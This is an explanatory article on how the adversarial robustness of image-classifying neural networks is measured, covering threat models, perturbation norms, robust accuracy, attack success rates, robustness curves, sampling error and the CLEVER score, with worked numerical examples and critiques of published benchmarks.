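# Measuring the robustness of deep neural networks against adversarial attacks

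## Adversarial examples and what a robustness measurement tries to find

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually by very little, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Deep neural networks, the layered models behind most image recognition, are vulnerable to such inputs even when they do very well on ordinary test data. Measuring a network's adversarial robustness means finding out how often it still gives the right answer when an attacker chooses the change. One reason to measure this is security, since some people profit when spam filters and malware detectors fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two more reasons: an attacker's search exposes rare failures that random testing would miss, and it reveals a gap between human and machine perception that accuracy on ordinary test data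 does not show.

### From a classifier to an adversarial example

Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

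Training also needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the classifier is on a given image x. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class y, written as L(x, y) = −log F_y(x) in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.4.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018). If the first class is correct in the example above, the loss is 0.41. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. If a small change to the image shifts the logits to 1.4, 1.6 and 0, the loss rises to 0.90 and the classifier predicts the second class instead of the first.

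The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, classified correctly. For each pixel value, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, then moved it in that direction by the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The two pictures look identical to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" and the altered version "gibbon" (reprinted with these labels in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

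Both the idea and the name predate the panda example. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients (the direction in which a function changes fastest) to get malicious PDF files past neural networks and support vector machines, an older type of classifier. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and every sample they studied, they found a nearly indistinguishable image that the network misclassified. In one batch, the network labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". Many of these images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

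A comparison in the same paper shows why robustness needs its own kind of test. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. When they searched for changes that would cause errors, changes about one-sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference with arithmetic. Suppose one unit of a network adds up the 150,528 numbers of a 224-by-224 colour image, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. If every number moves by 1/255 in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by about 5.9. If every number moves by the same amount in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the sum typically shifts by about 0.015.

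### The threat model

Whether a network is robust depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. A threat model states the assumptions about the attacker. Carlini and colleagues, much like Biggio and colleagues before them, divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon.

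An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular class. In malware detection, only one kind of error may matter, because an attacker benefits from passing off a malicious program as harmless but usually not from the reverse.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which includes the network's complete design and weights, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Some black-box attackers see probabilities and others see only the winning class, and the number of queries may be capped. An attacker without the weights can also train a substitute network and attack that, hoping that the attack also works on the original. Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluators should follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence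 works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, provided that it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A network that withstands every white-box attacker within some limit also withstands every black-box attacker within that limit, but the reverse is not always true.

For images, the attacker's capability is usually defined by a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size allowed. Four norms are common. The table uses them to measure two changes to an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

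| Norm | What it measures | Every value moves by 8/255 | One value moves by 127/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | pixels changed | 1,024 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | total change | 96.4 | 0.50 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | 1.74 | 0.50 |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any pixel value | 0.031 | 0.50 |

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust models, uses budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. The first change in the table just fits the ℓ∞ budget but is more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The second fits the ℓ2 budget but is almost sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget. A robustness figure therefore means very little unless it is reported with its norm and ε.

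The fraction 8/255 comes from 8-bit images, which store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Software commonly divides these values by 255, so one step becomes 1/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker simultaneously move every colour value of every pixel by up to eight steps in either direction. In an orange pixel with red at 200, green at 120 and blue at 3, red may end anywhere from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128, and blue from 0 to 11, since no value can fall below zero. Eight steps are about 3% of the full range. Some papers write the same budget as ε = 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. The panda's ε of 0.007 refers to GoogLeNet's input scale, where it equals one step.

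Researchers pick budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, Croce and colleagues allow 4/255. Goodfellow and colleagues could use 0.25 on handwritten digits because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

Norm bounds exclude many changes that would not fool a person. Rotating a picture slightly, for example, changes many pixel values by a large amount and would exceed any of these budgets. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attackers match real ones poorly, but defend the practice by arguing that a network that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This is a judgement rather than a theorem, and it implies that a good score under a norm is necessary for robustness in the wider sense, but not that it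 is sufficient.

Defences against these attackers fall into three broad families. Some change the training, most often through adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated as it trains. Others transform the input before it reaches the classifier, for example with JPEG compression, to try to remove the attacker's changes. The rest try to detect attacked inputs so that the system can reject them.

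### The ideal quantity, and why it is out of reach

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. The ideal measure of robustness asks more of each input. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change in the allowed set Δ. For a classifier f and n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ:

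robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of inputs i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the allowed changes include leaving the input unchanged. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still names robust accuracy as the main metric in the field.

Robustness is hard to measure because it depends on every allowed version of an input. A random sample is enough to estimate an average, but it can easily miss the worst case. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching. Checking every version is also infeasible. Under a budget of 8/255, most of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take 17 settings, which gives roughly 10^3780 allowed versions of the image.

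A better method uses the structure of the network. Many networks use a simple unit, the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If we fix which of the two each ReLU does, the network becomes a linear function, and searching for an error is easy. But n ReLUs allow up to 2^n combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), verifiers that guarantee an answer use a search whose running time can grow exponentially. Faster verifiers sometimes reach no verdict.

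Exact verification is hard in the worst case, but it succeeds on some networks. Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, because their algorithm could ignore many of the units. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual competition, whose results show the current limits. One benchmark used six image classifiers trained with the aim of making proofs possible. A leading verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks and ran out of time on 2,994 (5%), with a rate of 14% for one network. Another benchmark tests vision transformers, a newer and more complicated type of image classifier. Because these networks are hard to verify, the benchmark's proposers limited them to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters,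 and set a perturbation budget of 1/255. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the practical limit at a few million neurons.

How hard a network is to verify depends on its training as well as its size. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) compares a digit classifier with 500 ReLUs and an image classifier with 107,496. After up to 2,000 seconds per image, half the images remained undecided for the small network and none for the large one. The large network's training had made it easy to verify but left it with a clean accuracy of only 29%.

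### Ceilings from attacks, floors from proofs

Researchers usually cannot compute the exact figure, so they approach it from two sides. An attack searches for a harmful change. If it succeeds, it proves that the network is vulnerable on that input, and anyone can verify this by running the network on the altered image and checking that the change fits the budget and the answer is wrong. If it fails, either no harmful change exists or the attack missed one, and the failure alone does not show which. Carlini and colleagues therefore call robustness "a negative goal", because the defender has to show that no attack works, including attacks not yet invented.

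It follows that accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Every error found is real, and further errors may be waiting. Another attack added to the test can lower the figure or leave it where it was, but never raise it. (Authors who measure loss instead of accuracy state the same fact the other way round, as a lower bound on risk.)

The gap between this bound and the true value can be very large. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) retested several published defences with stronger attacks. One defence, which cleaned up images before classifying them, had kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet in its original evaluation with a budget of two steps. Under the stronger attacks, its accuracy fell to 0%. A different input-cleaning defence dropped from 75% to under 10% on CIFAR-10, while an adversarially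 trained network stayed close to 47%. Uesato and colleagues suggest that evaluators ask whether a failed attack would have found an adversarial example if one existed. The failure is evidence of robustness only to the extent that it would have.

A proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. If a verifier proves that a network classifies 42% of the test images correctly under every allowed change, true robust accuracy is at least 42%, whatever attacks come later. Liao and colleagues give both bounds for a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 2/255. The network classified 78% of unmodified images correctly. Attacks reduced this to 62%, and α,β-CROWN, the verifier that later won the 2026 competition, proved 42%. True robust accuracy is therefore between 42% and 62%, with 20% of images undecided. Both bounds depend on how much computation is used. With 10 seconds per image instead of 2,000, the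 same verifier proved only 34%. On six hard networks, Liao and colleagues' own method reduced the undecided share from 20–58% to 8–15%.

Both kinds of evidence also depend on software. Earlier competition rules allowed small numerical tolerances, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and the judges could in principle count both as correct. The 2026 organisers reran each reported counterexample in a fixed reference program and required the input to be exactly within its limits. They recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner.

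Croce and colleagues exclude lower bounds from their benchmark. They write that proof methods often underestimate robustness by a wide margin, especially when the network was not trained with such proofs in mind, and that the upper bounds from attacks are usually much closer to the true value.

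## Robust accuracy, attack success rate and minimum perturbation

For each test input, evaluators can record either whether an attack succeeded within a perturbation budget ε fixed in advance or, if they set no budget, the size of the smallest change that fooled the network. Each measure below summarises one of these two kinds of result across the test inputs, and different measures can rank the same two networks differently.

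Suppose an evaluator runs two attacks, A and B, on ten images. The table shows the smallest successful change each attack found, measured in ℓ∞ in units of 1/255. The network misclassifies image 1 before any attack, so its entries are 0.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| Attack B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 10 | 15 | 13 |
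| Smaller of the two | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 14 | 13 |

### Accuracy and success rate at one budget

The network's clean accuracy is 90%. To find its accuracy under attack at 8/255, the evaluator counts the images whose entry is above 8. Attack A leaves four such images (6, 8, 9 and 10), and so does attack B (7, 8, 9 and 10), which gives 40% in both cases. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, write this as a formula. If an attack a turns each input xᵢ into a(xᵢ) without exceeding the budget, then

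accuracy under attack = (1/n) × the number of inputs i for which f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ

Because this formula checks only the change that the attack happened to find, it gives an upper bound on the ideal robust accuracy.

The attack success rate describes the same outcome from the attacker's side, but researchers do not agree on what to divide by. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues count only the inputs that the network classified correctly to begin with:

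success rate = (the number of i for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ but f(a(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ) ÷ (the number of i for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ)

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides by all n inputs and counts every wrong answer within the budget, so an input that the network already misclassifies counts as a success even without a perturbation. Attack A broke five of the nine images that the network classified correctly, so its success rate is 56% by the first formula and 60% by the second. Dong and colleagues also divide by all inputs for targeted attacks, so the denominator may differ between their tables.

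Converting between these figures is easy for anyone who knows the clean accuracy:

robust accuracy = 1 − success rate over all inputs = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate over initially correct inputs)

An attack success rate measured only on initially correct inputs can mislead if it is reported without the clean accuracy. Suppose network A has a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 57%, while network B has a clean accuracy of 80% and a robust accuracy of 52%. The attack succeeds on 40% of the images that A initially classified correctly and on 35% of those that B did. B therefore looks more robust by success rate, even though it classifies fewer images correctly both with and without an attack.

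Metrics with similar names can give different results for the same attack. Holistic AI's *Metrics*, the documentation of a software library for testing models, divides "adversarial accuracy" by the number of initially correct inputs. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.metrics* includes an example with four inputs. The network classifies three correctly before the attack, which then causes an error on one of them but accidentally corrects the fourth. The library's function returns 67%, since two of the three remain correct. Dong and colleagues' accuracy formula would give 75%, because three of the four attacked inputs are classified correctly. Robust accuracy in the strict sense is at most 50%, since an attacker could have left the fourth input unchanged, and so misclassified.

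A changing denominator has distorted at least one published comparison. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) examined DEEPSEC, which Ling and colleagues had built to compare attacks and defences. DEEPSEC tested each defence only with altered images that had already fooled an undefended network. An attack that takes a single step towards the class with the lowest score fooled the undefended network on 134 of 1,000 images, and 39% of those also fooled an adversarially trained network. The many-step version fooled the undefended network on all 1,000 images and the adversarially trained one on 16.3%. The single-step attack therefore looks more than twice as strong, although it fooled the adversarially trained network on only about 52 images, compared with 163 for the many-step version.

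### Combining attacks input by input

Attacks A and B both leave 40% accuracy at 8/255, but they break different sets of images. Image 6 breaks at 9/255 under A and 7/255 under B, while image 7 breaks at 7/255 under A and 11/255 under B. An attacker who has a copy of the network can run both attacks on every image and keep whichever result works. Only images 8, 9 and 10 survive both, so the combined robust accuracy is 30%. Together the attacks break six of the nine initially correct images, a success rate of 67%, or 70% if image 1 counts as well.

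With several attacks, the evaluator can therefore take the worst case at two different points in the calculation:

- input by input: (1/n) × the number of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under every attack tried
- attack by attack: the lowest accuracy that any single attack achieves on the whole test set

Both figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, and the input-by-input figure is never higher than the attack-by-attack figure, so it is always at least as close to the true value. Carlini and colleagues recommend it for this reason, though they note that the strongest single attack often gives nearly the same result. It also gives each defence a single figure, so two defences can be compared under the same threat model even when one does better against attack X and the other against attack Y.

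Averaging accuracy over attacks is much worse, because an evaluator can raise a defence's score by adding weak attacks. Suppose the evaluator adds a third attack that fails on every input at 8/255, leaving accuracy at 90%. The average rises from 40% to 57%, even though the network is unchanged and the attacker has one more option. The input-by-input figure stays at 30%.

Carlini found a more extreme form of this mistake in DEEPSEC, which also averaged over different norms. He explained that a reported robustness of 60% would describe an attacker who picks a norm at random, with a 50% chance of ℓ∞, 45% of ℓ2 and 5% of ℓ0, then picks one of the attacks for that norm at random, and fails 60% of the time, although no real attacker would choose attacks this way. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC gave its highest average to a defence that earlier attacks had shown to be less accurate than standard adversarial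 training under every norm.

### Minimum perturbation

A fixed budget reduces each image to a yes or a no. On image 2 the attacks need 2/255 and on image 7 they need 7/255, but at a budget of 8/255 both simply count as broken. The minimum perturbation keeps the difference. For an input x with correct label y, it is

d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ is a valid image

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change δ in the chosen norm. If the network already misclassifies x, then d(x) is 0. An attack can only find some change that works, and a smaller one may exist, so the distances that attacks report are upper bounds on the true ones. Several attacks combine just as before: the evaluator keeps the smallest distance that any of them found for each input. *Adversarial Frontiers* uses the term "attack frontier" for the result, which in the example is the bottom row of the table.

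The usual summaries are the mean and the median. Over all ten images, the mean of the bottom row is 6.6/255 and the median is 6.5/255. Over the nine that the network initially classified correctly, the mean is 7.3/255 and the median is 7/255, so the denominator needs to be stated here as well.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance whenever an attack has no budget. With unlimited changes an attack should always succeed, so its success rate is uninformative. In practice attacks sometimes fail, and a failed attack has no distance to include in the mean. An evaluator can still compute the median by treating each failure as a very large distance, as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) report median distances for this kind of attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, and their graphs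 omit attacks that succeeded less than 50% of the time.

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) object that minimally changed examples give information only about an average level of perturbation, not the worst case. They prefer attacks that use the whole budget to make the network misclassify with high confidence. The objection is valid for the mean distance, because a defender cannot tell from a mean of 6.6/255 how many images the network still classifies correctly at 8/255. It is weaker if the evaluator keeps the full list of distances, which is enough to calculate robust accuracy at every budget.

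### The robustness curve

The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* defines it through the minimum perturbation:

ρ(ε) = (1/n) × the number of inputs i for which d(xᵢ) > ε

For the ten images, the curves have these values:

| ε (in 1/255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A alone | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
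| Attack B alone | 90% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Both, combined input by input | 90% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

Each curve starts at the clean accuracy and drops by 10 points whenever ε reaches the distance of another image. The combined curve drops by 20 points at 7/255 because images 6 and 7 both have that distance. It never lies above the curve of either attack, and it lies below both at 8, 10 and 14/255.

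Biggio and Roli drew similar plots and called them "security evaluation curves". *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert et al., 2019) proposed the curve to replace measurements at single budgets. Some researchers plot error instead of accuracy, so the curve rises. For example, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) defines the curve as the probability that a random input has a misclassified point within distance ε.

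If an attack is designed to find the smallest successful change, one run per image gives all the distances needed to draw the curve. Other attacks must be given a budget before they start, so Dong and colleagues use a binary search on each image. Each run halves the range of budgets that could be the smallest successful one, so six runs are enough to pick one budget out of 64.

The curve also helps to catch faulty evaluations. True robust accuracy can never rise as the budget grows, because any change that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. Carlini noticed a violation of this rule in DEEPSEC, where an attacker on handwritten digits succeeded less often with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 than with one of 0.2. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey, and the network must then give them all the same label. If the test set has ten classes of equal size,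 true robust accuracy at that budget cannot be above 10%, so a higher measured figure means the attack is missing errors. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the horizontal axis until the attack succeeds on every input.

The median minimum perturbation is the budget at which the accuracy curve passes through 50%. When Dong and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with repeated gradient steps, the median minimum perturbation was 0.030, slightly less than 8/255 (0.031). Consistent with this, accuracy at 8/255 was slightly less than half, at 48.3%.

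The mean appears in the graph too, as the area under the curve. Each image adds a strip of height 1/n that runs from zero to its own distance, so the total area is the sum of the distances divided by n. For the combined curve, that is 66/10, or 6.6. *Adversarial Frontiers* uses this area to compare attacks, with the formula

area = the integral of ρ(ε) from ε = 0 to the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero

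A smaller area under the curve means a stronger attack. In the example, the combined curve reaches zero at 14/255. Up to that point, the area is 7.2 for each of attacks A and B, and 6.6 for the two combined.

Cinà and colleagues point out that the area also depends on clean accuracy, so it is not a fair way to compare attacks run on different networks. The area of 6.6 is a clean accuracy of 0.9 multiplied by a mean distance of 7.3 over the initially correct images. A network with the same mean distance but a clean accuracy of 0.6 would have an area of 4.4, so an attack on it would look stronger without having found smaller changes.

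### When two curves cross

If one network's curve is higher than another's at every budget, all of these measures give the same ranking over the full test set, but the curves often cross. For example, on ten images, network P might have minimum perturbations of 0, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 9 and 9, and network Q might have 0, 0, 2, 3, 3, 6, 12, 14, 16 and 18, in units of 1/255.

| ε (in 1/255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
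|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Network Q | 80% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 30% |

Network P is ahead by 40 points at a budget of 4/255, but network Q is ahead by 20 at 8/255, so an author who reports only one budget can make either network look more robust.

If a single summary number replaces the budget, the ranking still depends on how that number is calculated. Network P has the higher median distance (6.5 against 4.5), while Q has the higher mean and therefore the larger area (7.4 against 6.1). Q's area is larger because fooling it on four of the images takes changes of 12/255 or more. If the evaluator stops counting at 8/255, the areas become 5.9 for P and 4.6 for Q, and P ranks higher. *Adversarial Frontiers* proposes ranking defences by area so that nobody has to choose a reference ε, but the ranking still depends on the upper end of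 the range. Large budgets should count only if an attacker could use them without changing what the picture shows.

In Dong and colleagues' data, median minimum perturbation and accuracy under attack rank two networks differently. Under the same repeated-gradient attack, a network that adds random noise had a slightly larger median minimum perturbation than one trained to make proofs of robustness possible (0.018 against 0.016), but its accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 was lower (23.5% against 34.3%).

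Testing at a few more budgets helps, but it does not guarantee a stable ranking. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two non-overlapping sets of budgets, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers so that the first classifier has lower error at every budget in one set and the second has lower error at every budget in the other. A network could therefore have lower error than another at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 but higher error at 6/255. Their constructed examples are artificial, but they also measured reversals between trained CIFAR-10 networks at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Of the 22 adversarial robustness papers they reviewed from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget and five examined a wide range.

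The shape of a curve can also be a sign that a defence fits its test too closely. Network P's accuracy barely falls up to 4/255 and then collapses, as one might expect if its designers had trained it to withstand exactly that budget. Risse and colleagues saw a milder change in networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, where the slope of the error curve changed near the training budget. They read this as a possible sign of overfitting. Training may have pushed the nearest errors just beyond that budget without making the network much more robust in general, which testing only at the training budget would not reveal.

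### Empirical robustness

IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences, includes a metric called empirical robustness. Nicolae and colleagues describe it as the average minimal perturbation that an attacker needs for a successful attack. If x′ᵢ is the attacked version of input xᵢ, and I is the set of inputs for which the attack changed the network's prediction, then

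empirical robustness = (1/|I|) × the sum over all i in I of ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ÷ ‖xᵢ‖

where |I| is the number of inputs in I. The trap is in the set I. An input that withstands the attack drops out of the average altogether, although it is the best evidence of robustness that the test produced.

In the ten-image example, a defence can raise robust accuracy and still lower empirical robustness. Assume that every image contains at least one value at full brightness, so that its ℓ∞ size is 1 and the division changes nothing. With a budget of 8/255, the combined attacks change the prediction on six images, at distances of 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 7 (in units of 1/255). Empirical robustness is the mean of these distances, 4.8/255. Now suppose that a defence protects the last four of these images from any attack within the budget, but not the first two. Robust accuracy rises from 30% to 70%, while empirical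 robustness falls by nearly half, to 2.5/255.

It can also mislead in the opposite direction, making the same network look more robust when the attacker is stronger. If the attacker's budget on the undefended network grows from 8/255 to 14/255, the attacks also succeed on the three hardest images, and empirical robustness rises from 4.8/255 to 7.3/255.

If an attack changes no predictions, there are no successes to average. Holistic AI's library implements the same formula, and its function returns 0 in this case. A network that withstands every attack would therefore receive the lowest possible score, even though, according to the library's documentation, a higher score means a network is harder to fool.

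The formula counts an attack as successful if it changes the prediction, even when the change corrects a mistake. It also divides by the size of the input, so the same change counts for more on a dark image than on a bright one. A plain grey CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 size of 11.1 if every value is 0.2 and 44.3 if every value is 0.8. A change of ℓ2 size 0.5 therefore counts as 4.5% on the darker image and 1.1% on the brighter one. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses ℓ2 by default, according to its current *art.metrics* documentation.

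The simplest remedy is to report how often the attack failed. *Robustness metrics*, the documentation of a smaller testing package, lists average distances over successful attacks only, but it also gives the numbers of successes and failures, so a reader can tell whether an average of 2.5/255 comes from two images or nine. Using a median that counts each failure as a very large distance also avoids the problem.

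### Sampling error

All these figures come from a limited number of test images, and another set of images would give slightly different results. Attacks are slow, so evaluators often use only part of a test set. Dong and colleagues attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 1,000 from ImageNet, and *Adversarial Frontiers* uses a fixed subset of 1,000 images from each dataset.

If the evaluator picks n images at random and measures a robust accuracy of p, the standard error is

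√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For p = 50% and n = 1,000, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. About 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the value for the whole population, so the margin is about ±3.1 points. With the same number of images, it is ±2.8 points at 30% and ±1.9 at 90%. With 10,000 images, the margin at 50% shrinks to ±1.0. With ten images and a result of 30%, the same formula gives ±28 points, so a real test that small would be nearly useless.

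The margin of error for a difference between two networks depends on whether they were tested on the same images. If each network had its own random sample of 1,000 and both scored near 50%, the margin on the difference is about ±4.4 points, so a lead of 2 points could easily be due to chance. On shared images the margin can be much smaller, because the images on which both networks succeed or both fail cancel out. Suppose network P withstands the attack on 520 of 1,000 images and network Q on 500. If P alone withstands it on 40 images and Q alone on 20, the lead of 2 points has a margin of ±1.5 and is probably real. If those counts are 160 and 140, the same lead has a margin of ±3.4. The two percentages are identical in both cases, which is a good reason to publish results for each image.

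This formula covers only the uncertainty from the choice of test images. It does not include model errors that an attack fails to find, and a larger test set does not reduce those. In some of the defences that Uesato and colleagues retested, the missed errors were far larger than any sampling margin.

Results can also vary from run to run. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of a one-step gradient attack 16 times and found a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Drawing a new random set of 1,000 images for each run would by itself produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. DEEPSEC published its results without error bars, and Carlini concluded that many of the differences between attacks in its tables were not statistically significant. If the variation comes from random choices inside an attack, the evaluator can treat each run as a separate attack and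 combine the runs input by input, which gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than averaging them.

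## Estimates and guarantees that do not depend on an attack

All the figures so far come from running attacks, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. To avoid this dependence, some researchers use a network's gradients to estimate how far an input is from an error, while others prove that no change within the budget causes an error.

### Loss sensitivity

The gradient of the loss at an image gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each colour value changes. Its ℓ2 norm is the steepest rate at which a tiny step can raise the loss. Nicolae and colleagues average this norm over the test set and call the result loss sensitivity:

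loss sensitivity = (1/n) × the sum over all i of ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖₂

A smaller value means that the loss is flatter at the test images. Computing it takes one backward pass per image and no search.

Loss sensitivity averages how steeply the loss changes at the test images and does not cover the points around them. Nicolae and colleagues describe it as an estimate of a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which a function changes anywhere in a region. A loss that is flat at the test images but rises steeply at a distance of 2/255 gets a good score, and one very fragile image hardly affects an average over a thousand.

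The measure also depends on how confident the network is. Suppose a two-class network gives an image's correct class a logit of 2 and the other class a logit of 1, which makes the probability of the correct class 73%. Multiplying all the network's logits by 10 doesn't change the predicted class of any image, altered or not, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of the correct class rises to 99.995%, and the loss gradient at this image becomes about 590 times smaller. The gradient grows at misclassified images, so the average can rise or fall while robustness stays the same.

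### The CLEVER score

A better estimate compares the gradient with the margin that an attacker has to overcome. Let c be the predicted class, j another class, and Z the logits. The network switches from c to j only when the margin Z_c − Z_j falls to zero. If the margin at an image is 3 and nowhere falls faster than 6 per unit of distance, the attacker has to move the image by at least 0.5. With Lⱼ as the Lipschitz constant of the margin, the general rule is

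safe distance = the smallest value, over all classes j other than c, of (Z_c(x) − Z_j(x)) ÷ Lⱼ

Multiplying the logits by 10 multiplies both the margin and Lⱼ by 10, so this distance does not change. For changes measured in ℓ2, Lⱼ is the largest ℓ2 norm of the margin's gradient. For ℓ∞ it is the largest ℓ1 norm, because an attacker can change every colour value at once and the effects on the margin add up.

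Knowing Lⱼ, or an upper bound on it, gives a guarantee. Szegedy and colleagues computed such a bound by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. The product is usually far too high, because the change that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. A constant that holds only within a ball of radius R around the image is lower and gives a longer safe distance. Computing it requires finding the steepest point in a ball with thousands of dimensions, which is too large to search exhaustively.

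Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed to estimate the steepest gradient from random samples. Their CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) takes five steps for an image x and a target class j:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius R around x and compute the norm of the margin's gradient at each.
2. Keep the largest of these norms.
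3. Repeat this for 500 batches to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end-point, â, as the estimate of Lⱼ.
5. Divide the margin at x by â. If the result is larger than R, use R, because the estimate applies only inside the ball.

For an untargeted score, the evaluator repeats the procedure for every other class and keeps the smallest result.

The fourth step is needed because even the largest of 512,000 sampled norms probably lies below the true maximum. A theorem from extreme value theory limits the possibilities. If the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution at all, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues use the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper end:

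G(y) = exp(−((a − y) ÷ b)^k) for y below a, and 1 from a upwards

where a is the end-point, b the scale and k the shape. For nearly all their images, a statistical test found no significant mismatch between this curve and the 500 maxima. That supports the fit over the range of the samples, but a small steep region that no sample happened to hit would leave no trace in the data.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox can weaken the estimate further because it saves time by reusing a pool of random points. By default, the pool is only ten times as large as one batch, so with batches of 1,024, all 500 maxima come from the same 10,240 points. Many batches then share their steepest point, although the theorem assumes independent draws.

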